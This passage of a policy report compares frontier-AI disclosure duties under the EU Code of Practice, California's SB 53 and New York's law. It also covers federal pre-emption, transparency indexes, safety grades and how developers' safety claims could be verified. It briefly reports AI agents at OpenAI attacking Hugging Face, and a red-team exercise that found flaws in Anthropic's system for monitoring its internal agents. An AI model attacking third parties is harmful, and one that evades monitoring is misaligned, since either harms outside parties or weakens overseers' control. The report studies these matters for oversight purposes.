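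Using one framework for both California and the EU brings the European deadline forward. California's law applies once training starts, so the company apparently needs a published framework by 1 April. If it approves the shared framework on 31 March, the company must give it to the AI Office within five business days, by 7 April instead of 19 April.

A shared framework also makes the company easier to sue, because California's attorney general can hold it to the measurable risk tiers it writes for the Code. The company might therefore prefer to write a separate, vaguer framework for the states.

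The deadlines can also differ. If the AI Office lets the company submit the full Model Report 15 business days late, that report is due on 22 September, but the transparency reports required by the states are still due on 1 September. The public would receive a summary of the risk assessment three weeks before European officials received the complete version.

### How much of the Hiroshima report is already written

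In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questions in version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework with the AI Act and the Code. According to an article published by the OECD, 80 per cent of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and 58 per cent of those have "strong or partial alignment".

The second percentage applies only to questions on subjects that the EU rules cover. Out of every 100 questions, about 46 would align strongly or partly with EU requirements, 34 would concern a subject in the EU rules but align less well, and 20 would have no EU counterpart. The 46 include partial matches, so a company could probably copy fewer than 46 answers with little editing.

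The 20 without a counterpart probably include some about an organisation's wider contribution to society. For example, the first version included questions about whether organisations support education that helps people understand AI, and what they are doing about AI's socio-economic risks. The EU's duties for model providers contain little on either.

Reports on the same subject may need different answers. The first version also included a question about whether organisations share information about incidents with others or the public. A company's confidential report to the AI Office is relevant, but a complete answer would also cover what the company tells customers, competitors and journalists.

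CeSIA's figures measure how much of the Hiroshima questionnaire the EU rules cover, so a company that has completed the questionnaire can't conclude that it has done 80 per cent of its European paperwork. It might have described its tests in a few paragraphs, which would fall far short of a Model Report.

The company can save staff time by reusing text from its EU documents, but Hiroshima reports are public, so it can't paste in its confidential Model Report unedited. The OECD also states that taking part "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks", and no authority has to accept a Hiroshima report in place of the document it requires.

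### Duplication, divergence and conflict

Companies often use the word "fragmentation" for several problems that need different remedies. Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, complains in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that different definitions of risk and transparency create "compliance headaches".

Duplication means giving the same evidence to several readers in different formats. The company in San Francisco summarizes the risks from its internal use of the model for both the Office of Emergency Services and DIGIT. The second summary adds little information, so a common form would save work without hiding anything from either state.

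Some duties diverge because their thresholds, definitions or deadlines differ. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Code's rule on cyberattacks seemed to require a report to the AI Office, while California's law probably required none. The EU and California also count training compute differently. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on generating private training text, its EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. California counts the training and any later fine-tuning but apparently not the text generation, which would leave the company below the state's threshold of 10²⁶.

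When the duties differ, a company can usually follow the strictest rule on each point. But it has to check which rule that is, because a jurisdiction with a short deadline may have a narrow definition of an incident.

Two rules truly conflict when one forbids or punishes what the other requires, so a company can't comply with both. The disclosure duties don't currently seem to conflict in this way, though some cases come close.

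### The closest cases

California requires the company to publish its framework, but good security may require it to keep parts secret. The state's law avoids a conflict by letting the company redact text to protect cybersecurity, public safety and trade secrets. The company can still send the full text to the European AI Office, whose officials must keep it confidential. Europe's confidentiality rules for officials don't restrict what the company itself publishes.

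The duties are harder to reconcile when test results are classified, as they might be if American officials helped to test whether the model could assist with nuclear weapons. The Code normally requires the Model Report to include all relevant test results, but sending classified results to EU regulators could be a crime. The Code avoids this conflict by allowing redactions that national security law requires, presumably including American law. California's SB 53 also allows national security redactions, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Such cases may be rare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, and National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes those tests as unclassified.

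A company may also worry that what it tells one authority will be used against it by another. Suppose it tells the AI Office in an incident report that its weapons filter had been failing for months. The Commission says it doesn't treat such reports as admissions of wrongdoing, but that assurance doesn't bind California's attorney general. If the company had called the filter reliable in its public transparency report, the attorney general could ask whether it had knowingly misled Californians.

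The two laws wouldn't conflict in this case. California would be punishing the false public statement, not the honest report to Brussels, and the company could have complied with both laws by telling the truth each time. But the risk of such a penalty gives companies a reason to write European incident reports as narrowly as they can, which makes the reports less useful.

True statements can also look contradictory when they answer different questions, as Anthropic's two statements about its automated-research threshold did in November 2026. A company that files with four authorities will often have this problem, so it needs someone to read all the filings together and explain the differences.

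Political pressure from Washington doesn't create a legal conflict either. The Trump administration's measures against AI regulation target state laws and don't forbid American companies to send documents to Brussels. A federal law banning such transfers would create a legal conflict.

Pressure from Washington could still weaken enforcement of the European duties. In *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, published in the spring of 2026, CeSIA doubted that the Commission was keen to stand up to Washington on AI, because its penalties against digital platforms had been slow and weak. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice, which is some evidence against that view, but it hasn't yet had to decide on a fine. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, EU leaders hope that President Trump's losses in the November elections will make a global AI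 agreement more likely. They have been promoting one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

### Accepting one filing for another

The most direct way to reduce duplication is for an authority to accept a document written for someone else. SB 53 allows this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, but failing to meet that standard also violates SB 53.

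The clause doesn't help much yet, because Congress hasn't passed an incident-reporting law for frontier developers and the clause doesn't cover foreign rules. A company that has sent the AI Office a thorough report on a theft of model weights that caused a death must still report the theft to California.

The states hardly need formal recognition for published documents. New York copied much of its text from California's law, and both states can read a framework on a company's website. One framework can therefore serve both if it is written to New York's level of detail and includes everything California requires.

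Nothing similar exists between the American states and the EU. Tech Policy Press describes the lack of mutual recognition agreements and official comparison tables as a general problem in AI regulation. Private organisations have made some comparisons instead. Before CeSIA's mapping, Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared the documentation requirements of eight policy frameworks and warned of an "inconsistent patchwork".

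The Code of Practice can serve as a common template even though no American state formally accepts it. It has the most detailed requirements for frameworks and risk reports, so a company that meets them has most of the material for the other documents. METR's example framework already combines the Code with SB 53.

Another article in Tech Policy Press calls the Code "a bridge, not a permanent foundation", to be used until European standards bodies publish harmonised technical standards. But those bodies are currently working mainly on standards for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, so the Code will probably remain the template for some time.

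If every authority relied on a common template written for the Code, any gap in the Code would affect them all. Some variety is therefore useful. California's reports on internal use, for example, can reach officials long before the EU's Model Report does.

### Should Congress override the state laws?

Federal pre-emption would reduce duplication and divergence within the United States, either by replacing state laws with a national one or by blocking them without a replacement. The Senate rejected the second approach in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI*, 2026).

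President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify such laws. National Law Review reported that by May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review and the Federal Communications Commission's work on a national disclosure standard had both stalled.

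An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days of the order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who welcomed the White House's later proposals for a federal law, also says that the power to pre-empt state laws belongs to Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

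In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed another route to pre-emption in a draft policy statement, which treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law. Even if it had that power, the theory would apply poorly to SB 53, because a company can publish a truthful safety framework and still obey the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

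#### What the bills would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) published a 269-page draft bill in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, but states could still regulate how people use it. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed independent auditors every six months.

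As written, these federal duties are stricter than California's. The maximum federal penalty is $1 million per violation per day, while California's is $1 million per violation. But the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. Its original version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though it is debatable whether a bar on "new" obligations would affect laws already in force.

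#### The case for a single standard

Supporters of pre-emption want to spare companies from following 50 different sets of rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned in March of a "growing patchwork" (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said the cost falls particularly heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

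The argument is weaker for frontier disclosures than for AI regulation in general. Schruers's main example was age-verification law, where some rules require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the data needed to do so. That is much closer to a true conflict than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Small businesses don't have to publish frontier safety frameworks, and the three states' laws are still similar enough that a large company can use most of the same documents for all of them.

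The state laws may not stay similar. New York is considering minimum standards for frameworks, and Illinois has added an audit requirement. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. If 20 states adopted slightly different definitions of an incident, a company would need lawyers to classify each event 20 times, and the public would learn little from the extra filings.

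A better argument for a federal law is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. Fiefia accepts this even though he opposes broad pre-emption. A national office could also employ more technical experts than a state emergency agency and compare incidents across the country.

#### The case for keeping the state laws

Defenders of the state laws point out that the states acted because Congress hadn't. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to leave AI unregulated and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He doesn't object to national rules in principle, and thinks SB 53 would be a good model for them.

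States can also try different approaches. Nobody yet knows whether annual audits catch more failures than public frameworks do, and Illinois's experience with audits from 2028 could help answer that. A three-year freeze that stopped those audits would prevent the comparison. It would also stop states from responding to new dangers for a period that Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI."

These objections apply mainly to a federal law that sets a ceiling, which state rules can't exceed. A federal law can instead set a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in place. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, a ceiling would replace New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would let New York keep it.

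A federal floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place, protects the public better but gives companies less of the uniformity they want. It can also be difficult to apply. For example, a federal law might require a report of every serious intrusion within 15 days, while a state law might require one within 72 hours but only after an injury. Someone would then have to decide whether the shorter deadline or the broader coverage is more protective. Congress could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the laws one duty at a time or by naming the state laws that survive.

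#### After the November 2026 elections

The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

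Democrats can now block a federal law that broadly bars states from setting stricter rules, but they will struggle to pass a federal minimum that states may exceed on their own. They are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, and far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Blair Levin, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted in October that Trump was unlikely to sign a bill that left the state laws standing. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant and former adviser at the commission, thought Congress might still agree on pre-emption limited to safety testing.

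At a discussion in Washington on 1 December, Butler said he didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident of a comprehensive one. State legislatures may move sooner, since Democrats also won full control of six more states. The company in San Francisco should therefore prepare its September 2027 release assuming California's and New York's laws will both still apply, and watch for new ones.

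## Whether the disclosures are complete, true and useful

A developer can publish every document the law requires and still mislead its readers, or publish truthful documents that nobody uses. Suppose a developer reports that outside experts tested a new model for 20 working days. Anyone can check that the report exists, but to learn whether the experts had 20 days, a researcher would have to ask them or see the company's records. The report is useful only if it changes a reader's decision, such as a hospital's choice between models. Researchers have mostly counted documents, and far fewer have tested whether the documents are true or looked for anyone who relied on them.

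### What developers publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded companies that build general-purpose AI models, also called "foundation models". The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is something a company could disclose, such as the amount of compute in the final training run or the system prompt. The indicators cover the resources behind a model (34), the model itself (30) and its use after release (36).

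IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models after release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects a model's ability or answers it memorized.

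| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall since 2024 looks worse than it is, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses different indicators and sets a higher bar for several of them. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

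The 2025 scores are best read as a baseline, because they came out just before SB 53 took effect and eight months before the Commission could fine anyone. Signatories of the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics like usage policies. They had signed only months earlier, so the Code may explain little of the difference.

The index also counts only public information. Google, OpenAI and Amazon got no points for basic facts such as the size and architecture of their models. All three have signed the Code, under which the AI Office can obtain those facts in confidence. A low score therefore doesn't show that a company is breaking European law.

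Smaller developers often publish on Hugging Face, where a "card" describes each model or dataset. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 English-language cards that mention the AI Act. In 1,128 of them, the mention is mostly a short statement about who is responsible for complying, with nothing on how. Such a statement doesn't tell a company building on the model what the developer did to comply. Some developers may have published a proper training-content summary without naming the Act, and a search for mentions would miss those summaries.

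### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on what they do about safety as well as what they publish. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The top grade, A+, is worth 4.3 points. The earlier grades below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

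| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral AI | – | F (0.33) |

Small changes in score mean little, because the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators between the two editions. OpenAI dropped a grade over a difference of 0.03 points, but xAI's fall is too large to dismiss in this way.

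The index scores companies partly on their policy views, as well as on transparency and safety work. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could disclose everything and still lose marks for not endorsing it. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That is only a partial defence, because Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and scored higher.

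Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey either, which makes its grade hard to interpret. The institute admits that it can't easily tell a company with weak safeguards from one that says little about them. It also can't verify what companies claim, and has to assume that official reports are true.

### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies against the eight commitments that companies first made in July 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had joined only in July 2024. The evidence ends in December 2024, so the scores are not current.

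On protecting model weights, the average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of such protection. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences, and they had never promised to. A few of the 16 companies also hardly develop models of their own. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how secure the weights were, but they show that the public had no way to know, because nobody had set up a system for monitoring the commitments.

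Companies have often kept their promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to write a safety framework. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) counts twelve developers that published one. They have been less faithful to the promise to stop if the risks were too high. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system has started to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

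### Revisions that readers miss

Companies often rewrite their safety frameworks, and most readers rely on the company's own summary of what changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how much these summaries leave out. He collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, one commitment at a time. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the threshold, the strength of the obligation or what follows from a test result. For each material change, he checked whether someone reading only the company's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

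xAI published no account of its revisions, which made up four of the pairs. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's own account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or the general type of change | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Across all twelve pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In their accounts, companies did not clearly identify 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold for automated research partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its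 capability levels.

Zhu argues that a company can meet both California's duty to justify a revision and the Code's duty to explain it by making a general remark, such as that its safeguards are now less prescriptive. He found no sign that SB 53 had helped, but his eight pairs are too few to show the law's effect. The share of material changes that were not clearly identified was 60 per cent in the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards.

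He proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show the changes, but not which of them matter. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. That revision contained 86 material changes, and the company's account omitted 27 of them.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Claude models did much of the sorting, although their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies Zhu assessed, and Zhu was the only human who checked the results. Different Claude models often disagreed on whether an account had described a change fully or only partly. They agreed much more on whether it had mentioned the change at all, and the finding that companies prefer to announce good news held in every check. Zhu measured what the public can learn, not whether anyone broke the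 law. A signatory of the Code may have sent the AI Office a fuller explanation than it published.

### Checking whether a statement is true

Developers write nearly all of these documents themselves because only they have the training records, the unreleased models and the test logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits. The open letter of November 2026, which Uuk summarises, calls on the EU to verify claims about compute and test results.

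Officials could check a compute claim against hardware records. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but its data centre's records show that it used 10,000 H100 chips on the model for 60 days. At half their peak speed, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared figure could be right only if they averaged about 18 per cent of their peak speed, perhaps because they stood idle for long periods. Officials could then ask the developer to explain the difference, though the records alone wouldn't prove that it had lied.

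Test results are also fairly easy to check if officials can use the model. If a company claims that its filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, officials can send 300 similar requests and should see about three failures. Twelve failures would be strong evidence against the claim, since filters that met it would fail twelve or more times in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

It is much harder to check what people inside the company did, such as whether anyone investigated the alarms from its monitoring system. Each verification method suits some claims better than others.

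| Who checks | What they can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, by testing the model | Whether the model and its safeguards perform as claimed | Too few staff to test many models |
| Outside experts, through an API | What the version they receive can do | They can't see how the company uses the model internally |
| Yearly auditors, in Illinois from 2028 | Whether the company followed its own framework | The company chooses and pays them |
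| Evaluators inside the company | How its monitoring, security and staff work in practice | They depend on the company's invitation |

An auditor who displeases a client may lose the next contract. This doesn't make audits worthless, since companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts. But financial auditors check accounts against standards their clients didn't write, while an Illinois auditor will check a developer against the developer's own framework.

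### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) explains how this would work. The evaluators would normally work in the developer's offices, where they could use its internal systems, read its documents and question its staff. Most outside evaluators so far have only sent text to a model through an API, so they couldn't examine the setup around it, including monitoring and network restrictions. Weaknesses in that setup contributed to the summer's incidents.

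Two short trials had already taken place. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. After the attack on Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

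Companies worry that an evaluator working in their office may overhear confidential plans unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can also control access more easily in an office than over a remote connection. The company can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take home and make them wait before joining a competitor. Nuclear power, banking and meat production all have on-site inspections.

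AI evaluators are less independent than inspectors in those industries, because the inspectors have a legal right of access and the evaluators need the company's agreement. An evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to soften criticism. Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to settle the terms in advance, so that evaluators keep editorial control and the company can remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings. They also want a public report at least every quarter. A contract like this protects evaluators while it lasts, but the company can refuse to sign another.

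Each assessment also takes up the time of engineers who could be doing other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a member of staff to coordinate the visit, which would help the company but not increase the number of qualified evaluators. They also recommend continuous assessment. If six days at one company produced more material than a team could read, continuous assessment at several companies would take far more people than either trial used.

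### When the test itself is wrong

An honest evaluator can still reach a false conclusion. Tiedrich (2026) points out in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that tests often fail to predict how a model performs in real use. Models may score too highly, or test conditions may differ too much from those of real use. Some critics might conclude that audits should wait until the science improves.

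But much of what an auditor verifies doesn't depend on that science. She can establish whether a test took place, which version of the model the company used, whether the safeguards were on and whether the published figure matches the log. A company could misstate any of these facts. She can't yet confirm with much confidence the final claim that the risk is acceptable. An audit report should therefore state which claims the auditor checked. Otherwise, readers may take confirmation that the company ran its tests as confirmation that the model is safe.

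### Who has decided differently

The clearest cases of disclosures leading to decisions involve regulators. In August 2026 the AI Office sent formal questions to companies that had not published a training-content summary, so it was able to act even on a missing disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the Commission about their July incidents before it questioned them further, but the press had covered the incidents so widely that the Commission would probably have asked anyway.

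In June 2026 the American government took the more drastic step of restricting an Anthropic model, though accounts differ on the details. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release because of national security concerns. An AFP report carried by NDTV instead describes a ban on releasing the Mythos model to foreigners, which the government lifted on 30 June. Neither account links the decision to a particular disclosure, and officials may have relied on their own information.

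Indirect evidence suggests that business customers lead developers to disclose more. The three companies that scored highest in the 2025 transparency index sell mainly to other businesses. Companies of this kind earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about the resources behind a model. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, which a person using a free chatbot can't do. But the scores don't show that any customer changed supplier.

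A developer's published promise could help someone who claims in court that the developer was careless. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits over AI companies' loss of control of their systems, and families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides. It isn't clear that any court has yet decided such a case on the basis of a safety framework or system card.

Investors seem the least troubled. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a public statement, which now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, criticised the company for the risks it takes. Anthropic had itself warned that AI might threaten human existence. The company still raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering.

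This doesn't mean that investors ignored the warnings. An investor who fears a global catastrophe can't escape it by buying other shares. A warning that a model is extremely powerful may even make the company look more valuable. For instance, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, it was both reporting a danger and promoting its technology.

### Discipline or polish

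Supporters of disclosure argue that companies behave better when they know that others will read about what they do. The transparency index offers some evidence that pressure can change what companies publish, at least while it lasts. When the researchers began asking companies for reports in 2024, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of this progress disappeared when fewer companies took part the next year. It is harder to show that pressure changes how companies build their models.

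The opposing argument is that disclosure rewards good writing. Zhu considers two theories from sociology that might explain his results. In the first, the people who write a changelog know only about the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. That would explain gaps in the accounts, but not why companies leave out bad news more often than good. The second theory, that organisations maintain an official image that differs from what they do, fits the pattern better. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose, since the writers may simply be proud of the new parts.

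Disclosure may also put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that looks hard for dangerous abilities and reports them gives critics evidence to use against it, while a competitor that never looked has nothing to report. November's statement targeted Anthropic, which had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. But the signatories objected to the risks Anthropic takes, not to its openness about them, and its record share sale suggests that the criticism did it little harm.

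Rules can make honest disclosure less damaging to developers by punishing a missing test more severely than a bad result. Letting developers report confidentially to a regulator also helps. Neither measure ensures that a polished document matches what the company does, so someone has to compare the two. Anthropic's documents are among the most detailed in the industry, but an outsider with three weeks' access still found weaknesses in its monitoring that the company hadn't known about and so couldn't have disclosed.
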